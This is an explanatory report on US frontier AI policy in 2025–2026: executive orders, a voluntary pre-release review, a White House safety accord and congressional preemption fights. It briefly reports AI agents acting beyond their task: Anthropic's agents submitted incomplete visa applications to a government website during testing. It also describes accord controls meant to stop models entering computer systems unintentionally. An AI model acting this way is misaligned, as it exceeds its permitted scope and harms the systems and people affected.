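Legislators in California, New York and Illinois bargained for months over each of their frontier AI laws, and Congress has yet to pass one. A president can act much faster through executive orders and voluntary agreements, which don't need a vote in Congress. On 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, President Trump ordered agencies to set up reviews of the most capable models before release. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei called for slower development, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House.

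Neither gave developers a new legal duty, nor did a July 2025 order described in Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That order told agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first, so a developer with no federal customers could ignore it.

### What Biden's order required, and how it ended

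President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was unusual because part of it bound companies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classes the order as applying mainly to the government, and most of its instructions were to agencies. The requirements for companies relied on the Defense Production Act. A company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not give officials the power to stop a release if test results were alarming.

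In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

Biden's voluntary arrangements with AI companies outlasted his executive order. Sixteen companies had promised the White House in 2023 and 2024 to test their models, protect them from theft and report on them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody undid those promises when the order ended. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed in August 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and it continued to work with both companies. That year its testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's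 ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The mandatory part of Biden's policy disappeared first. The promises and testing agreements probably survived because they required little of the companies and contained nothing for the new administration to object to.

### The June 2026 order, draft by draft

Trump's own order on frontier models went through at least three versions, and the evidence for the first is thin. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* repeats reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on a planned order, and that an early, unsigned draft would have required review before release. No named official has confirmed that draft. A mandatory version is at least believable, though, because some officials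 spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

The second version is much better documented because Politico published the text on 22 May, as PPC Land reported. In this draft, review had become voluntary. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations selected for early access. The draft also ruled out any mandatory licence.

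The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, then cancelled it. Lennett attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted, but gives no source for the calls they are said to have made. Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* that his concerns included the length of the review window.

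About two weeks later he signed a nearly identical order, and the main documented change was that the window had been cut to 30 days. The executives cannot have defeated licensing with their calls in late May, because the draft they objected to already excluded it. If a mandatory draft ever existed, officials had dropped the idea earlier, and no public record explains why.

Industry pressure may well have shortened the window, since the president raised the same complaint as the industry. The evidence still falls some way short of proving capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The drafts are dated, but the reports of the calls are unsourced, and it isn't obvious that 90 days would have served the public better. The longer window would have given government testers more time to find dangers, but the banks, hospitals and utilities that need a model to find security flaws in their own software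 would have waited up to two months longer for it.

### How the review works

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build the review. They had to create a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

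A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building will qualify. If so, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners, whom they choose together. The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and public release, and it gives officials no power to postpone either.

Biden's order required companies to submit reports, while Trump's asks them to hand over the model itself but lets them decline. Trump's order also covers less, because its threshold is based only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it. The security agencies have taken over the main role from the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, is only one of several bodies they must consult.

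Unlike the compute thresholds in the state laws, the classified benchmark measures a dangerous ability directly, and developers can't train a model to score low on questions they have never seen. The drawback is that a company has to ask whether the order covers its model, because it can't work that out for itself.

Most of the order concerns defence against hackers. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and the government would coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Under a standard clause at the end, the order gives nobody a right to sue, so a firm that officials kept off the list of trusted partners would need another legal ground to challenge them.

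Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, approved of the order's voluntary, phased approach. Critics disagreed about whether it did too little or too much. Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Lennett reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the order as a win for the "military-industrial complex" and thought it was voluntary in name only.

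Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute was particularly worried that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled one such company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk shortly before the Mythos announcement.

### A voluntary review that nobody outside can read

In late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model, how the review would work and whether companies could really refuse it, according to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. An unnamed White House official told Semafor that agencies had finished the framework by the order's 1 August deadline. Unnamed people familiar with the plans said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before a briefing on 4 August. If they were right, the agencies hardly followed the order's instruction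 to design the framework "with AI developers".

The White House then declined to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. The order calls for secrecy only about the benchmark, not the rules for taking part. A small developer that was not at the briefing has to decide whether to join without being able to read those rules.

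Officials had already been using their leverage for weeks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted three episodes between June and early August: an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the approval of a limited group of organisations for early access under unpublished criteria. De Mooy inferred that developers complied because they expected resisting to be worse for them.

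A rough calculation makes that inference plausible. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a day from its existing models and expects a new one to add $10 million a day. Waiting 30 days for a review would cost it at most $300 million, while a 19-day shutdown of its existing models would cost $1.9 billion. It should accept the review if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such a shutdown by more than about 16 percentage points. After the order against Anthropic, whatever prompted it, other developers had to take the possibility of a shutdown seriously.

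De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably examine dangerous models before release but objects to the lack of public rules. Under export controls, officials have for decades published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that trigger a review, while keeping their assessment methods secret. They could do the same for AI by naming the abilities that make a model subject to review. Developers who dislike the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, which at least have time limits, should compare them with the powers officials already use.

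### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 commitments, are not among them. Each signatory promised four kinds of control over its frontier models. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for each of them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

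| Control | What the company promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
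| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and the auditor, and oversee repairs | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The outside audit makes the Accord stronger on paper than California's or New York's law, and its auditors would start about a year before those in Illinois. But the companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. The Accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each of the six companies could have a different auditor using a different method. The auditors report to each company's own board, so the public might never learn that an auditor had found a failure in a developer's monitoring.

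Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days (by 28 November). The order doesn't change what any company must do. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so the new usage will confuse readers of government documents.

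On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The Force first met on 15 October and set itself a 120-day term, ending on 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and a risk study under Sacks, who had reportedly helped to stop the May draft.

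The report to the president will cover risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

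The Force first acted after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. It responded by telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," the Force warned, as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton says a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and confirms that mandatory incident reports are under consideration.

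A task force cannot fine anyone, so Clayton has to rely on other agencies. He told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memorandum, under which prosecutors should notify the new task force, when it asks, before seeking charges in a matter involving AI. That could make enforcement more consistent, but it also gives political appointees a chance to stop a case against a favoured company.

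By mid-November the tone had softened. At a 12 November meeting, members of Trump's AI task force discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, and heard about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). An unnamed official told Bloomberg that members also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months (Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*).

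A sensible argument for that change is that a company will disclose less if it expects a lawsuit after every disclosure. OpenAI and others had often taken weeks or months to reveal what their agents had done. But relief from liability works best in exchange for a duty to report, and the administration had not yet imposed one, so companies could receive the protection and still withhold their most embarrassing incidents.

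### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The 2023 commitments are the best guide to what the Accord might achieve, because Wang and colleagues checked them in detail. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight promises, which covered areas such as testing for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. The researchers used the wording of the commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

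A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises. One commitment, for instance, includes "protecting children", and it is hard to say how much protection is enough.

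The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Six companies later signed the Accord. Five of them had joined the 2023 commitments, and they averaged about 71%. The sixth, xAI, had not joined.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none earned full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements. All 16 described what their models can do, which is information they would want to give customers anyway.

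These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A firm with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, so the 17% may be too low. Secrecy doesn't explain the low scores on the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, because a company has to advertise a reward for anyone to claim it. The average on that promise was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Other parts of the scoring were generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images because they made no models that generate them, and the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that undermined it.

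Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%, and the researchers suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. If so, much of the 53% reflects what the companies were already doing before they signed.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the kind of company that signs them and let the public verify the results. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 text, especially since the companies accepted dates in December. It fits its signatories reasonably well, although Nvidia mainly sells chips. It does badly on public verification because none of its four controls requires a company to publish an auditor's name or findings.

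### When a promise is worth having

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that they give officials things they could not otherwise get quickly. No federal statute lets the government examine a new model before release, but the testing agreements let CAISI do so. The agreements also let governments and companies try methods that nobody understands well enough to put into law. If an auditing technique proves useless, six companies can drop it at their next meeting, whereas a legislature would need to amend a statute.

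Promises can also gain legal force later. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned could face a case. Like the safety policies published under SB 53, the promises could help a court decide whether a company was careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tugboats did not generally carry radios at the time. The judges reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt reasonable precautions. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would have an easier time because the leading companies have written down which precautions they consider necessary.

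A voluntary scheme covers only the developers that choose to join. A developer that expects an audit to go badly can stay out of the Accord, and one that has signed can leave when a rival gains ground. Security executives doubted that the June review could work on goodwill alone. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said in Infosecurity Magazine that such programmes succeed only with real accountability. She noted that the reporting of software flaws improved after companies set up channels and deadlines and offered legal protection to people who reported in good faith. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurer Cowbell, thought the government could not oversee frontier models by itself and suggested a body that developers would pay for and regulators would back with legal authority.

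Judging by the 2023 commitments, voluntary promises seem to work for tests and reports that leading developers already value, but work poorly for costly precautions that outsiders can't see, such as protecting model weights. A legal duty would add the most for those precautions. Secret reviews backed by the threat of export controls put pressure on companies, but how much depends on who is in office and which companies that person likes.

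A signed promise can also make a later law easier to pass. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its controls into laws or regulations. New York's legislature had already cited developers' existing safety frameworks as a reason to require them. If the new Congress wrote the Accord's four controls into a bill, Google, Meta and Nvidia would find it awkward to call those controls unworkable after promising to have them in place by the end of January.

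## Dividing authority between Congress and the states

If Congress passes a law on frontier models, it will have to decide what happens to the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress can override as much or as little of those laws as it chooses. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but Congress has not enacted that ban. The main House bill has not been enacted either, and by November 2026 its lead Democrat was rewriting it as a national minimum that states could exceed.

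### Three designs, tested on the Illinois audit

Congress could treat a state duty, such as Illinois's yearly outside audit, in one of three ways. The Illinois requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A freeze, or moratorium, stops states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set period without replacing them. Under the House's ten-year version, Illinois could have kept its audit requirement in law but could not have enforced it before mid-2035. A freeze can also outlast its original period. In 1998, Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

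Congress can set a ceiling, a federal rule that states may not add to. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would do this for frontier safety. It would replace Illinois's audit requirement with a federal requirement for yearly audits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the audit reports and sue for penalties. Because the federal fines would be much larger than the state's, Illinois's attorney general might have more power over the biggest developers than under state law.

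A federal ceiling would still let some companies avoid audits. A developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over the past 36 months would need an audit under Illinois law, but it falls below the federal bill's spending threshold, and Illinois could no longer require one. The greater problem is that if audits turned out to miss an important danger, Illinois legislators could not tighten them and would have to wait for Congress.

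A floor sets a national minimum and lets states demand more, as the federal minimum wage does. Illinois could then require auditors to judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, which its present law does not do. But a floor protects only state rules that are stricter than the federal one, so Illinois's existing audit might no longer apply to every developer. For the largest developers, the federal audits and licensed reviews would probably be more demanding than the state's audit, and a court might decide that they replace it. The $600 million company would still face the state audit.

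A federal AI law that let stricter state laws stand would need to define "stricter" and specify whether to compare whole laws or single clauses. Federal medical privacy rules, which also leave stricter state laws in force, define "more stringent" for this purpose.

| Design | Example | Illinois's audit | Could Illinois tighten it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | House bill of May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years, with no federal audit | Not with any effect until the freeze ends |
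| Ceiling | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Replaced by a federal audit that state attorneys general can help enforce | No |
| Floor | Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Survives where it is stricter than the federal audit | Yes |

### The ten-year freeze and the 99 to 1 vote

House Republicans put the freeze on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a reconciliation bill on taxes and spending. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the freeze and would have voted against the bill because of it. Her vote alone would have defeated the bill, so its passage is weak evidence of how many House members supported the freeze.

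Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the freeze on state AI laws to satisfy the Senate's rules for reconciliation bills. His version made the freeze a condition of receiving $500 million in new broadband money, so a state that declined the money could keep enforcing its laws. Forty attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to remove the freeze.

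Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about how the freeze would affect a state law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the freeze to five years. It also exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Child safety groups argued that companies would use this phrase to challenge the laws that the compromise was meant to save. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and offered an amendment to strike the freeze.

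Republicans held 53 seats, so the amendment needed only four of their votes if every Democrat supported it. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins already opposed the freeze, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had argued for letting states experiment. Once the freeze was certain to lose, its remaining supporters had nothing to gain by going on record against parents, musicians and their own governors. The vote also came in the early morning of 1 July, in the middle of a long series of votes on amendments. Even Cruz, who had negotiated the freeze, voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and he had announced two days earlier that he would not run again.

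The 99 to 1 vote shows that a freeze on state AI laws with no federal safeguards was too unpopular to defend in public, but not how many senators opposed overriding those laws in principle. Republican leaders evidently thought the question was still open, since they tried again within five months.

### Lawsuits, broadband money and a letter to Utah

On 18 November 2025 Trump urged Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules in the annual defence bill or pass it separately, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said they were considering it (Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025)). The attempt had failed by early December. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who disliked having different rules in each state, was willing to displace state law but objected that "it can't simply be replaced with nothing" (Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for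 Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025)).

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money for anything other than building networks under a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast reported that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Legisletter lists 34 cosponsors for Don Beyer's House bill to cancel the order, but Republicans controlled the floor.

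The broadband condition looks legally weak. Conditions on federal grants generally need authorization from Congress, and the Senate had just rejected a very similar condition by 99 to 1. The task force's lawsuits also face difficulties. The task force could argue that a state unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce when its law affects AI companies everywhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all of that pork came from other states.

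A free speech claim might do better against laws that make developers publish safety plans. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on their content policies. That court's decisions do not bind federal judges in Illinois or New York.

The administration has also tried to use a federal agency to override state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that existing federal law overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. Even if adopted, the statement would not bind courts.

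There are few court rulings so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced the act with a weaker, notice-based law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The change suggests that a lawsuit can alter a state law even without a ruling on its validity, though Colorado legislators had doubts about the act and had already delayed it. As of 29 November, it was unclear whether the task force or the commission would produce a ruling before Congress legislates.

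A White House letter may have been enough to stop an AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Opposing the White House on AI did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting Republican senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

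### How the federal bill moved towards a floor

After defeating the freeze, Blackburn proposed her own national bill. One summary from her office describes a version that would have displaced state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which would include the Illinois audit. Her March 2026 draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would have displaced state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq. The Illinois audit would probably survive that wording, because a company can usually hire a state-mandated auditor and still obey federal law. The draft also included bills on child safety and voice cloning, the two subjects over which the 2025 compromise had collapsed. The White House published its own framework on 20 March, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

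Trahan and Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and could still apply their general laws on privacy, civil rights and product liability. Trahan told Hendrix that she would displace state law only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, and that displacing it without a meaningful standard would amount to a moratorium.

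The sponsors' use of the word "federalize" caused some confusion. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, listed the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as ones the draft would "federalize" and two other California laws as ones it would "preempt". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no such distinction in the bill. In the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, "federalization" is the heading of the section that displaces state laws. Yet the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would leave the state safety laws in force.

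The ban covered two other California laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and the other requires labels on AI-made images, sound and video. The draft would have replaced the labelling rule with voluntary standards and would have limited transparency duties to frontier developers.

Trahan's office also described the draft as cooperative federalism in the tradition of the Clean Air Act, because state attorneys general would help enforce it. The comparison is only partly right, because the Clean Air Act lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants. The draft would have let states enforce the federal standard but not raise it.

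Two software industry groups supported the draft, but Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already begun advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against preemption, and progressives there joined the campaign (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court. Even safety groups that welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk rejected the trade. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

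On 23 July, the sponsors introduced the draft's safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would ban state laws only on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and reviews, and incident reports, so the two California laws on training data and labels would no longer be at risk.

This narrowing persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to call the bill the best proposal so far (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*). But the new ban had no expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the market for private auditors and verifiers would take years to develop.

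The objection applies more to some duties than to others. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until about the end of June to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license verifiers. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so the department would be ready before then if it met its deadlines. But California already requires incident reports, and that requirement would end at once, even if nobody had yet appointed the federal official meant to receive such reports. An endorsement from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, posted by Capitol Releases, suggests an easy fix, which is to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

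The July text also bars states only from imposing "new substantive obligations", so a lawyer for Illinois could argue that an audit requirement signed on 6 July 2026 was not new when Congress acted. But Trahan's summary lists the Illinois act among the laws the clause targets, which suggests that the clause is meant to cover it. A court would have to decide unless Congress clarified the wording.

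On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a revised summary that called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal act. Politico reported that the revision also extends incident reporting and adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She has not released the full text, so nobody can yet check how it defines "more protective".

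The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would give the government emergency authority over dangerous models. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, wanted her state to have room to write its own safeguards. Maloy's support matters because Trahan may soon lose her Republican partner over the same principle. But the sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text, so their bill is further from a vote than Trahan's.

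### The cost of a patchwork and the case for experiment

Companies that operate nationally argue that fifty different laws would waste money and slow the spread of AI. The most ambitious estimate comes from the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, who calculated in November 2025 that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. That revenue would shrink or vanish if state laws slow adoption less than the economist assumed.

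The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of those laws deal with subjects such as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots for children, not with training frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all of the 131 laws in place, so it could deliver only a small part of the promised saving.

The patchwork of frontier safety laws is much smaller. Suppose each state's law costs a developer with $600 million in annual revenue $2 million a year. Fifty such laws would cost it $100 million, or a sixth of its revenue. The three that exist would cost it $6 million, or 1%, and probably less because Illinois and New York copied so much from California. A developer can comply with all three by writing one safety framework, reporting incidents by the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor for Illinois. The cost argument is therefore mainly about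 laws that states have not passed yet. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that the longer Congress waits, the harder it becomes to displace state laws.

Defenders of state authority say that states can try out ideas on which Congress cannot agree. The federal bills support this view, since DLA Piper found that the safety sections of the June draft borrowed heavily from recently enacted state frontier laws. Without the laws in California, New York and Illinois, Trahan and Obernolte would have had far less tested language to start from, and perhaps a harder time persuading developers to accept it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also calls the states laboratories of democracy. It adds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies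 already did became law.

That last finding weakens the case somewhat. An experiment is most useful when the versions differ and someone compares the results. The three frontier laws differ mainly in reporting deadlines, fines and the Illinois audit, and two of the three have not taken effect. So far states have shown which bills a governor will sign, but not which ones make a catastrophe less likely.

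A better reason to let states go further is that federal officials might not enforce a national law. A president who dislikes AI regulation could leave the responsible office empty or appoint someone who never opens a case. Trahan's office said that state enforcement would keep the federal government from being a "single point of failure". Even if federal law set a ceiling on state rules, state attorneys general could partly solve this problem by enforcing the federal law. But that would not solve it if the federal department wrote weak minimum requirements, because the states would be enforcing a weak rule.

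### What developers want in return for national rules

OpenAI already preferred federal rules when it opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with federal testers. The proposal would have replaced legal duties with voluntary cooperation. That June, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws as too blunt and asked Congress for a national transparency standard.

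By 2026 both companies supported outside audits and were offering more detailed terms. In June Anthropic published a framework for national rules, and by early November it had shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents and accept regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. In return, it would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

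Anthropic's framework would cover developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would therefore cover a lab with huge research spending but no sales, which could avoid the heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's draft would protect companies more in an emergency than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision later. The draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and would bar every other agency from suspending one. Anthropic may want this protection because an export control order shut down its own models for 19 days. The requirement would also protect Anthropic's competitors, and a judge might well stop a secretary from abusing the power for political ends. However, going to court would delay a suspension when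 hours could matter.

Developers have often been more precise about displacing state laws than about what should replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a blueprint that a frontier developer put before policymakers in June 2026. The blueprint specified preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring whether a model is safe. It also reduced liability for severe harm to a single principle, although the institute thought the other duties depended on liability to have consequences. If Congress copied such a plan, state laws would end on a fixed date even if the federal standard had not yet been worked out.

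The companies' response to a federal floor will show how much they value national safety rules for their own sake, because a floor would give them new federal duties without ending the state ones. A developer that mainly wants every competitor to take precautions should still support it, while one that mainly wants relief from state legislatures should lose interest. The companies' statements before November don't show which they want more, because they were bargaining over bills that offered both.

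### After the November elections

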